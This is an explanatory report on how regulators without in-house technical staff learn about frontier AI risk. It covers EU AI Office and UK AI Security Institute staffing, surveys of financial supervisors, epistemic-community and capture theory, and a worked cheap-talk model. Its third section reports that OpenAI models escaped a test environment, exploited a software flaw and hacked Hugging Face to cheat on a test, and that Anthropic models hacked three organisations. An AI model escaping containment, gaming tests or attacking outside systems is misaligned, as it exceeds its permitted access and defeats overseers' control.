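# How knowledge of frontier AI risk reaches regulators who lack in-house technical expertise

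## What regulators need to know about frontier AI and what expertise they have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse across many subjects. Companies can connect one to tools such as a web browser to make an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train these models, and public bodies in many countries now have to make or enforce rules for them. Many of those bodies employ few people who can judge a technical claim about a model, so they depend on outsiders for much of what they know.

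The most ambitious rules so far are in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the large-scale dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address: disasters involving pathogens, toxic chemicals or radioactive and nuclear material; cyberattacks; the manipulation of people; damage to fundamental rights; and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction. Assessing these dangers requires different specialists. A microbiologist who can judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a pathogen may not be able to judge whether an agent could break out of a test server.

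Loss of control was the most speculative item on that list until July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had more or less escaped its control. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

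### Three kinds of missing knowledge

An official who read that news might lack general understanding, the skill to judge a test, or facts about those models.

General understanding covers what developers do when they train a model, what a test environment is for, and why a model would attack a stranger's servers to get a better score. People who write rules need this before anything else. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), the Cambridge researcher Harry Law argues that anyone drafting a rule that sets a threshold for computing power, or one that specifies what outsiders must be able to audit, has to know how developers train and deploy models.

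Fewer people can judge a test or a safety claim. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave novices no real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. How reassuring that is depends on how long the trial ran, whether the testers pressed the model as hard as an attacker would, and whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested. People mostly learn to ask such questions by running tests themselves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess those models as even smaller.

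Regulators also need facts about particular models, such as which tests the developer ran, what went wrong in them, which safeguards are in place, and who already has access. They can't learn these facts from a course. The developer has them, and a regulator gets them when the developer volunteers them, the law compels disclosure, an employee reports them, or the regulator runs its own tests on the model.

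Evidence about regulators' "capacity" is hard to interpret when the term combines general knowledge of AI, the skill to assess a developer's evaluations, and access to information about a model. A training course may leave officials much better at explaining how a language model works but no better at finding weaknesses in a developer's evaluation. A first-rate engineer without access to the model can study only what the developer has published. A complete file on the model does little for an agency where nobody can understand it.

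### How knowledge gets in

Regulators can build in-house expertise, meaning staff who can assess technical claims without relying on outsiders. Regulators without such staff get their technical understanding through four main channels.

A fellowship places a scientist or engineer in a government office or legislature for a fixed term, usually funded by a foundation, a scientific society or the government itself. Anyone in the office can ask the fellow basic questions, but the fellow leaves when the term ends unless the office finds them a permanent post.

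Donor-funded technical assistance is expert advice and training that a development bank, a foreign government or a foundation pays for. The World Bank, for instance, helps financial authorities in poorer countries strengthen their supervision methods and install supervision software. The wider aim, called capacity building, is to leave the authority able to do the work itself.

Expert networks connect specialists across institutions and countries, and officials draw on their shared judgement. The AI Act created one such network, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that formally advises the AI Office and national authorities. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began.

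Company disclosure covers what developers tell a regulator about their own models. Some of it is voluntary, as when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its model Mythos. In the EU, much of it is now compulsory. The AI Office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Office can also interview company staff during an investigation, as McNeil notes, and it runs a confidential reporting tool for employees who think their firm is breaking the Act.

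Fellows, trainers and expert panels can pass on general understanding and some skill in judging tests, but they mostly lack inside facts about unreleased models, as the regulator does. The regulator can get those facts only through disclosure or direct testing. Disclosure risks information capture, in which the regulator comes to depend on facts that the regulated firms select and supply.

### What policymakers do with research

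Knowledge from any of these channels may serve three purposes. Its use is conceptual when it changes how an official understands an issue, and instrumental when it shapes a particular decision. Its use is tactical when someone cites it to defend a position they already held or attack one they already opposed.

One finding can serve for all three. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies run on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

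A bank supervisor who reads this might start to think of any new hacking ability in a closed model as something criminals will have within about half a year. This is conceptual use, because it changes how the supervisor sees the problem but doesn't change any rule. If the supervisor then gives banks four months to repair known flaws because that is the short end of the lag, the use is instrumental. The use would be tactical if a ministry that has always opposed limits on closed models quoted the same figure to argue that limits are futile, since an open equivalent will soon follow. A ministry that wanted limits on open models could quote it just as easily.

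The type of use affects what researchers can measure. Instrumental use may leave a trace in the text of a rule, but conceptual use often leaves none, even when it matters more. Tactical use produces many citations, which can make a programme look influential when it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

### Staff, money and pay in the AI bodies

The AI Office in Brussels and the AI Security Institute in London have both published enough about themselves to be compared. The AI Office enforces a law. The AI Security Institute, a directorate of a UK government department, does research and tests the most powerful models before release, without the backing of an equivalent law. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow.

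The figures below come from Transformer and date from August to autumn 2025, except where a cell gives another date.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 125 in 2025; more than 140 by mid-2026 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | 27 "technology specialists" recruited in 2024; most of an AI safety unit of about 40 in 2026 | About 90 |
| Budget | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start; a further £120 million pledged in October 2026 |
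| Advertised pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, on rigid scales | Above typical civil-service rates |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Hiring | Several months | Faster, with exemptions from much normal procedure |

The AI Office has grown more slowly than announced. In February 2024, Euronews (2024) reported a plan for some 100 staff, 80 of them from outside the Commission, with no extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. In May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the Commission's statement that the Office would have more than 140 people when it opened on 16 June. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* counted more than 100 experts, though this may exclude support staff. The European Commission later gave a total of more than 125,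 including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

The figure "more than 140" reappears only in mid-2026, this time as a count of people in post. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes it from a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. On these figures, the Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had promised for its first day. It also either missed its later plan to add 35 people to its 125 staff by the end of 2025 or lost staff about as fast as it hired them.

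Estimates of the size of the AI safety unit, the part of the Office that matters most here, differ slightly. Virkkunen's reply gave over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a figure of about 40 from a *New York Times* investigation published at the end of September. The differences could reflect departures, different dates or definitions, and they matter little in practice.

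The Office's total size in late 2026 is less certain. McNeil reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Forkast, a less reliable source, put the total at roughly 165 in August. It also described a call for about 40 contract staff, including technologists, lawyers and operations staff, with a deadline of 8 September. If these are the same posts McNeil reported, some jobs on the "new team" in July's headlines were still being advertised in September.

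London hired much faster partly because of pay, though pay may matter less than it appears to, since neither body can come near the companies, where senior technical staff can earn seven-figure packages. The Office's salaries are good by the standards of European universities. Eligibility probably matters more. Only EU citizens can work for the Commission, which also faces some political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is already very small. Many of those people have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The Commission also lost some candidates who took other jobs while it processed their applications.

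The top posts were also slow to fill. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed an adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Office has still attracted good people, including a researcher from the UK institute, though at least two of its staff moved to the institute in 2025.

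Risto Uuk, one of the main critics in Transformer's article, also writes the newsletter above and works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and, as the article discloses, gives money to Transformer's publisher. These ties are a reason for caution about this account's interpretation of the staffing figures, more than about the figures themselves, which come from the two bodies.

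The totals of 250 and 140 are a poor measure of the gap, because several of the Office's six units promote AI in robotics, health and other fields. Comparing the institute's 90 or so technical staff with the technical majority of the Office's 40-person safety unit gives the UK roughly two to four times as many, on figures about a year apart. The British count may well be out of date, because it predates the new funding that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026.

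Even a perfect count of staff would leave out most of what one wants to know. It would exclude outside help, such as that from the Scientific Panel or the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also would not show whether anyone in the safety unit has ever tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Virkkunen mentioned cybersecurity as the typical background, which covers one risk on the Commission's list well but hardly touches others. Nor would a count show what access staff have to models. The AI Office can now compel companies to provide access, while the UK institute depends on their cooperation but has more people who can judge a test.

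Estimates of the staff needed are well above current levels. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures come from people who want stronger enforcement, but the safety unit would have to grow to several times its current size to reach either.

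The third body in this comparison is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with an initial budget of about $10 million, less than a tenth of its British counterpart's. Comparable figures for its current staff, pay and budget are hard to find. This gap matters because several of the leading developers are American.

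Calls for more technologists in government come from the AI industry as well as from people worried about risk. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, urge regulators to hire computer scientists and AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers. They expect agencies with such staff to grow more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI. They may be right. People with opposite aims can both want regulators to have this expertise, because it helps them see what a rule would do.

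### Financial authorities and the gap in poorer countries

Specialist AI bodies are well staffed compared with the rest of the public sector, but most of the regulators who will have to deal with frontier AI supervise something else, such as banks, medicines or power grids. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on an online survey of 130 central banks and other financial authorities, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, and on parallel surveys of 352 financial firms and 146 AI vendors. Of the authorities, 79 were in emerging and developing economies (defined as all countries below the World Bank's high-income line) and 51 were in advanced economies. By region, 35 of the 130 were in Europe, 32 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in North America.

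The Centre asked the authorities what constrains them in monitoring the use of AI in finance. They could choose several answers.

| Constraint | Emerging and developing economies (79) | Advanced economies (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 75% | 57% |
| Insufficient AI technical expertise | 62% | 41% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 48% | 35% |
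| No standard measures of fairness, explainability or risk | 43% | 39% |
| Insufficient funding | 38% | 20% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 29% | 22% |
| Reluctance or slow responses from firms | 8% | 8% |
| No major constraints | 15% | 20% |

The largest gap, 21 percentage points, is in technical expertise. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large, though it could easily produce the 13-point gap in tools. The two groups differ little on standard measures, presumably because nobody has good ones yet.

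The row on firms' reluctance shows that hardly any authority complains of companies withholding information. But few authorities have asked for it, so the lack of complaints does not show that the facts are easy to get and that only the skill to use them is missing. Only 24% of those that answered the question collect data on how far the firms they supervise have adopted AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. For AI-related cyber risks and defences, only 13% collect data, although 57% of authorities put AI-driven cyber threats among the leading risks.

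These answers come from a voluntary, non-random sample, and the Centre warns that organisations already engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If that is also true of authorities, the shortage of expertise is probably worse than the table suggests, especially in countries from which nobody replied. The answers are also self-assessments, so each authority rates its expertise against its own idea of what the job requires. An authority that has never tried to check a vendor's claim may not know what it lacks, while one with a team of data scientists may be very aware of its shortage. Authorities also have some temptation to exaggerate their lack of expertise to organisations that fund training. The Centre reduced it by keeping replies confidential and giving partners such as the World Bank only anonymised data.

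Figures on authorities' own use of AI need even more care. In the Cambridge survey, 20% of authorities described their use as advanced, compared with 40% of financial firms. The share was 33% among authorities in advanced economies and 10% elsewhere. S&P Global's *Closing the Gap*, based on a separate survey of 148 financial supervisors, also finds that they lag behind the industry. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of supervisors use AI, up from 24% a year earlier, but that figure covers only 35 institutions and includes any use at all. The most common use was summarising documents, and an authority that uses a chatbot to summarise complaints may be no better able than before to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

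The survey is also less informative about frontier risk than its timing suggests. It was published in April 2026, the same month Anthropic released Mythos, whose ability to exploit software flaws alarmed banks and their supervisors, but the respondents had answered by January. Authorities, firms and vendors each ranked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people on every task, 21st when asked to pick priority risks from a list of 22. Even so, half of the firms and 28% of the authorities expected it by 2030.

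Authorities say they want to learn. When asked what holds back their own use of AI, 48% cited a lack of training, compared with 17% of firms, and 47% cited difficulty finding AI talent. Outside assistance has so far played a modest part in their rule-making. As references for their AI frameworks, 13% cited technical assistance from multilateral institutions, while 42% cited the EU's AI Act. The Standard reported that Harish Natarajan, a World Bank official, said at the launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI.

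A World Bank study for the G20, summarised by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, suggests that regulators take years to build expertise in AI. By mid-2025 only a limited number of authorities in emerging and developing economies were using AI for core supervision, and even those were in early adoption, testing or pilots. Authorities that had moved beyond drafting and summarising to tools that analyse complaints or check supervisory documents for risks had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. Many authorities, particularly in Africa, reported trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff.

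## Theories of how expert knowledge enters policy and how it is distorted

A regulator that can't spend years building its own expertise has to rely on other people's judgement. Political scientists have studied how experts persuade governments to adopt their view of a problem, and economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an adviser who wants a particular decision.

### Epistemic communities

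The best-known account of experts' influence is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal International Organization. Haas wanted to explain why governments with different interests sometimes settle on the same policy. He pointed out that a government facing a new technical problem often doesn't know what it wants, although most theories assumed it did, and that it may work out its interests with the help of whoever explains the problem.

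An epistemic community, in Haas's definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for what counts as good evidence
- a common policy project, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

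A group of biologists who test whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen might all think that preventing a mass-casualty attack justifies some inconvenience to honest users. They might believe that novices fail mainly because nobody helps them when an experiment goes wrong, and that only controlled trials with novices can show whether a model provides that help. If they also campaign together for testing models before release, they fit the definition of an epistemic community.

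Like an epistemic community, a lobby has values and a policy aim, but its members needn't agree on causes or evidence. Economists share methods without sharing a political goal, though a school such as the Keynesians may share both. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, and a lobby to carry on.

Such a group starts to gain influence when leaders become uncertain. A crisis, or a scientific finding that makes the news, convinces them that they don't understand a problem. They can't tell how a decision would affect them, so they can't tell who their allies are, and their usual procedures stop working. They need more than raw data, so they look for advisers who can explain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from each course of action.

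Experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes what, how the problem bears on other problems, where the country's interests lie and which policies might work. Leaders make the final choice, but experts narrow it by ruling out options. In Haas's account, experts offer knowledge they agree on, which may be false.

An epistemic community's influence lasts longer if its members take posts in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Haas expected them to do so and to bring their view of the problem with them. Large organisations rarely reopen old decisions without a new crisis, so that view can outlast the alarm that first led officials to listen. Haas's own case study in the 1992 special issue of International Organization was the protection of the ozone layer.

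If Haas is right, the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 are the kind of shock that leads regulators to seek advice. The long vacancies at the top of the EU's AI Office also seem to matter beyond staffing, since whoever fills such a post brings a view of what the danger is.

Haas wrote after governments had spent decades rapidly hiring specialists. In 1983, scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15% of the US government's white-collar workforce, compared with 6% of the workforce outside government. In frontier AI, however, most of the expertise is inside the companies.

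### Do experts have influence of their own?

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviews the main criticisms of the concept. Ronald Krebs argued that leaders may take experts' word on the effects of pollution but seldom ask them about the basic issues of international politics. He also suspected that experts might be serving their own careers or countries. David Toke doubted that experts handle crises any better than governments, and both critics doubted that experts get easy access to decision-makers.

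Haas had already conceded that the distribution of power between states limits what any group of experts can achieve. In the same 1992 issue, John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could agree only on matters outside the political fight.

Governments also choose their experts. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, distinguishes expert communities that form in the research world from those that governments assemble, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. For instance, European leaders who wanted a currency union appointed the Delors Committee of monetary experts to work out how to create one.

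Cross replies that many experts already work inside government, which solves the problem of access, and that a group convened by officials can develop independent views. For example, when senior military officers who represent their countries in Brussels are told by their governments to oppose an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions. Haas similarly thought that experts called in for political cover could end up moving policy in a direction leaders hadn't planned.

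These replies show that experts can have independent influence, but not that this is common. The European Commission set up the AI Act's Scientific Panel, so the panel's influence would be clearest if the Commission followed panel advice that it disliked.

The test Haas proposed for his account is laborious. A researcher has to list the community's members, work out their beliefs from early writings and testimony, trace their contacts with officials, and look for other explanations of the outcome. The researcher should then compare countries where the community was active with countries where it wasn't, and the years before, during and after its activity. Dunlop found 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 introduction, but very few identified an epistemic community by the four things its members are supposed to share. Most used the term for any group of experts who give advice.

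Cross suggests treating a community's strength as a matter of degree and measuring it by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and how far they share professional norms and a common culture. On this hypothesis, more cohesive groups are more persuasive. But influence may instead produce cohesion, since a group that ministers listen to has good reason to meet often. The concept still excludes some cases. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (2015), Cross concluded that two EU bodies full of senior security experts, the European Defence Agency and the Intelligence Analysis Centre, were not epistemic communities. Ethan Kapstein's bank supervisors, in the 1992 issue, also differed from one. But the complaint that the framework describes more than it explains persisted, and *Bureaucratic and Market Sources of Epistemic Authority* (2022) attempted to resolve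 it.

Experts also disagree, and governments can then pick the ones they like. According to Jeremy Youde's research, one group of experts in South Africa defended the standard account of AIDS, while a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different account and set of policies. Dunlop's research on livestock growth hormones found that American and European experts read the same evidence differently, and that each side's reading served to justify its government's policy. Haas had granted that politics tends to settle the matter when experts disagree.

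The usual reply is that disagreement can end, as it did in Cross's example of cholera. Scientists disagreed for years about whether a microbe or foul air caused the disease, and governments could agree on international sanitary rules only after the scientists reached a consensus in the late 1890s. Experts on frontier AI have less time. Open models now catch up with the hacking skills of closed ones within months, so a finding about who can do what may be out of date before experts agree on it.

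Even when officials learn from experts, they may not learn in the way Haas had in mind. Dunlop describes five routes: officials may update their beliefs on the evidence, come to share the experts' values, use the experts to gain an advantage, borrow their authority, or adopt their views out of habit. A relationship can change from one route to another, as when European Commission officials at first dealt with their advisers on growth hormones in a calculating way and later came to share much of their outlook. Habit is the most worrying route for a regulator with few specialists, because officials who have learned to trust an adviser may stop questioning the advice.

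### When officials use advice

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that scientific advice is more likely to lead to action when it is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Advice is credible when its users think the evidence is sound, salient when it bears on a decision they have to make, and legitimate when they think the people who produced it were fair to everyone with a stake in the outcome.

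A developer's own safety report might be credible to engineers and highly salient to a regulator about to rule on a release, yet campaigners may reject it because the developer wrote it. A panel with members from 60 countries would have a stronger claim to fairness, but the model might have been on sale for a year by the time the panel reported.

An earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, discusses these trade-offs, drawing on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. Different audiences judge the same advice differently, and improving one quality can weaken another. Cash and colleagues also write about thresholds, which suggests that a report with too little legitimacy may fail however good its science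 is.

Much of the remedy is the routine work of keeping researchers and officials talking throughout a project, translating jargon and settling disputes between them. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends several ways to organise this, including having research scientists work inside the agency that needs them. Fellowships also place researchers inside agencies, but for a fixed term.

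The evidence for the three criteria comes from case studies, more than 30 of them according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Later work has applied the criteria elsewhere, as in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* reports that donor-backed centres for satellite data gained legitimacy from their place inside respected regional institutions. But it is hard to tell from such cases whether officials used the advice because they found it credible or called it credible because they had used it. The criteria work better as a checklist for designing an advisory body than as a way to predict whether anyone will listen to it.

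Credibility also depends on the user's perception, and it can be undeserved. An official who can't check the evidence has to rely on signs such as reputation, confidence and seniority, all of which AI companies have in plenty.

### Capture by money, culture and information

Regulatory capture happens when special interests bend regulation to serve themselves at the public's expense. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes how special interests could capture AI regulators through money, culture or information.

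Money influences policy through campaign donations and the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, presumably because toughness is a sign of competence. Others find that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office. These findings can both be true if officials build a reputation for most of their term and start looking for work near the end. But banning such moves makes the regulator a worse place to start a career, and the AI Office already struggles to hire.

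In cultural capture, which requires no payment, officials come to identify with people in the industry, defer to them because of their status, or feel loyal to them after years of working together. This is the same socialisation that Cross counts as a strength in an epistemic community. When an official has spent a year with a company's engineers and now shares their view, it is hard to tell from outside whether the official was captured or persuaded by good arguments.

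A company can achieve information capture without lying, by giving a regulator more technical documents than it can review or by sharing only the results that suit the company. Von Knebel attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to arrangements that let Boeing certify much of its own work, which led the US aviation regulator to miss critical faults.

Von Knebel borrows Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, and weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but much less than it could. The distinction matters when reading the brief's examples. US drug companies pay fees that fund much of the review of new drugs, and von Knebel notes that approvals have become faster while more drugs have been withdrawn after reaching the market. This might be capture, or it might be roughly what one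 would expect when an agency spends the fees on more reviewers and patients get drugs sooner, before rarer side effects have been discovered. The brief also selects failures as its cases, so it can't show how often regulators who depend on industry avoid capture.

Von Knebel recommends building enough expertise inside the regulator to evaluate companies' claims, and putting safeguards around outside help. Panels and consultations alone are not enough. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and the proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were dropped from its guidelines. A regulator can also hold every required consultation and still be unable to weigh the answers. This is a form of isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of a working institution without its ability to do the job.

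### How much an interested expert can tell a regulator

A model from economics describes more exactly what a regulator loses when it can't check what it hears. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows the truth and a listener who has to act on the expert's word. Economists call this cheap talk because the expert can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a regulator must decide how freely a company may release a model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (no restrictions). The right decision, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the company knows t. The regulator wants its decision, a, to equal t and suffers a loss of (a − t)². The company wants the decision to be higher by b, so its loss is (a − t − b)². Both know b.

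The company can't credibly report t exactly. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company with t = 0.40 and b = 0.05 would claim 0.45. A regulator that knew this would subtract 0.05, so the company would claim 0.50, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from its figures.

The company can credibly report a range. Divide the scale into intervals and let the company say only which one contains t. The regulator's best response is the midpoint of that interval. For the reports to be honest, a company whose t falls exactly on a cut-off must not care which of the two neighbouring intervals it reports. Its ideal decision, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between their midpoints. If the cut-offs are t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, this means

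tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length d, the lengths add up to 1 when

N·d + 2b·N(N − 1) = 1.

Since d must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2b·N(N − 1) is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the others have lengths of 0.333 and 0.533. The cut-offs are therefore 0.133 and 0.467, and the regulator chooses 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. As a check, a company at the first cut-off wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300.

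Variance measures the regulator's uncertainty about t, and it is 1/12 before the company's report. The report places t in an interval of length L with probability L, leaving a variance of L²/12. On average, the share of the original variance that remains is therefore the sum of the cubes of the interval lengths, 0.002 + 0.037 + 0.152 = 0.191. The report removes about 81% of the regulator's uncertainty.

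With b = 0.2, only two intervals are possible, with lengths of 0.1 and 0.9. The cubes of these lengths add up to 0.73, so the report removes 27% of the variance. At b = 0.25 the lower interval shrinks to zero, and at that value or above the company can't convey any information.

The intervals are always narrowest at the end of the scale that the company dislikes. With b = 0.2, a company that says "restrict this model" tells the regulator that t is between 0 and 0.1, while a company that says the model is fairly safe tells it only that t is between 0.1 and 1. A regulator should therefore learn much more when a company admits that a model is risky than when it says the model is safe.

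The company suffers from this too. Its expected loss is the regulator's remaining variance plus b², so it would do better if it could commit to telling the truth. These figures are the best case. The same model always has another outcome, in which the regulator ignores the company and the company has no reason to say anything useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found errors in the original proof that outcomes with intervals exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

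### A second expert

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the model to two experts who speak in turn. The listener always gains by consulting both if their biases are opposed, but never if they are biased in the same direction. A regulator would therefore gain nothing by consulting a second developer that wants looser rules to the same degree as the first.

A simple rule shows why. Suppose a safety group also knows t but wants the decision to be lower by b. The company proposes a figure, and the group can accept it or propose a lower one. The regulator adopts the group's figure only if it is at least 2b below the company's.

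If the company tells the truth, the group's ideal is only b lower, so a cut of 2b or more would leave the group no better off, and the group accepts. If the company exaggerates, the group gains by objecting, and the company ends up with a worse decision than if it had been honest, so it tells the truth. The rule fails only at the bottom of the scale, where there is no room for a cut of 2b. There the company says only that t is below 2b, and the regulator chooses b.

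With b = 0.05, the regulator learns every value above 0.1 exactly and loses 99.9% of its uncertainty. With b = 0.2, it loses 94%, compared with 27% when it hears only from the company. Krishna and Morgan show that the listener may learn everything if the experts can answer each other in a longer debate.

This depends on the strong assumption that the second expert knows as much as the first. Outside critics of AI companies usually don't. A campaigner who suspects a model is dangerous but hasn't seen the test results can't tell an honest figure from an exaggerated one, and will be tempted to object to both. Opposition becomes informative when the opponent has inside access, for example as an evaluator whom the company has to let in, or as an employee who reports to the regulator in confidence.

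### The ability to check

A regulator with some expertise needs less information from the company. Suppose it can run a test that shows only whether t is above or below 0.5, and both sides see the result before the company speaks. The test alone removes 75% of the regulator's uncertainty, and the company may then help narrow down where t lies within the remaining half.

The regulator can also let the company decide. This removes a surprising amount of uncertainty because the company uses everything it knows, but its decision is always too lax unless t is 1. The table gives the share of the regulator's expected squared error that each arrangement removes in the best case.

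| Company's bias, b | Possible reports | Company's word alone | Crude test, then company's word | Company and an equally informed opponent | Company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% | 91% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% | 82% | 99% | 89% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% | 75% | 94% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 75% | 88% | 38% |

The crude test is worth ten percentage points when the company's interests are close to the regulator's, and 48 when b is 0.2. In-house expertise therefore helps most when the regulator has most reason to distrust its source. The last column also helps to explain why sensible regulators let companies certify their own work. When the bias is small, self-certification works better than listening sceptically to the company. The danger is that the regulator has misjudged the bias, or that the bias grows under commercial pressure while the arrangement stays the same.

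The result changes if the company can prove what it says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which experts may withhold evidence but can't lie. A company with the highest value, t = 1, will show its evidence. The regulator will then infer that a silent company has a value below 1, so a company with 0.9 will show its evidence too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower value. A sceptical regulator therefore learns everything, however biased the company is.

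For this to work, the regulator has to know that the evidence exists. Otherwise, when a company says nothing about a dangerous capability, the regulator can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Someone at the regulator must also be able to judge the evidence, or a 200-page report is no more useful to them than a claim they can't verify.

Many real cases fall in between, because a false statement is possible but carries a penalty. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik adds a second channel, in which misreporting is penalized, and finds that communication approaches pure cheap talk as the penalty becomes small. The AI Office's fines and its confidential channel for employees may deter false reports, but only if the company thinks that someone would notice.

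### Limits of the model

The percentages above depend on the squared losses and on the assumption that every value of t is equally likely. The general pattern, that a biased expert gives coarser information, depends less on these assumptions. Squared losses also treat a decision that is too strict by 0.1 as equally bad as one that is too lax by 0.1. A regulator worried about a catastrophe would consider the lax decision worse, and would therefore see a weaker case for letting the company decide.

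Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the regulator knows b, the gap between the expert's interests and its own. Real regulators don't know b, and they may also be unsure what they want from a decision, which is the condition that Haas thought gives experts their influence. In the model, the expert can change what the regulator believes about t, the facts only the expert knows, but not what the regulator values, so the model can't account for cultural capture. It also leaves out reputation, because it covers only a single exchange. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for ten years has an added reason to be honest today.

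The single scale is also a simplification, because a model can be safe in biology but dangerous in cybersecurity, and a company may be frank about one area and evasive about the other.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert already knows the truth. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) instead has the expert choose what to find out before speaking. AI developers face this choice because tests for dangerous capabilities take money and staff. A developer that expects the regulator to discount good news and act on bad news has less reason to run them.

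## Historical case: the ozone layer

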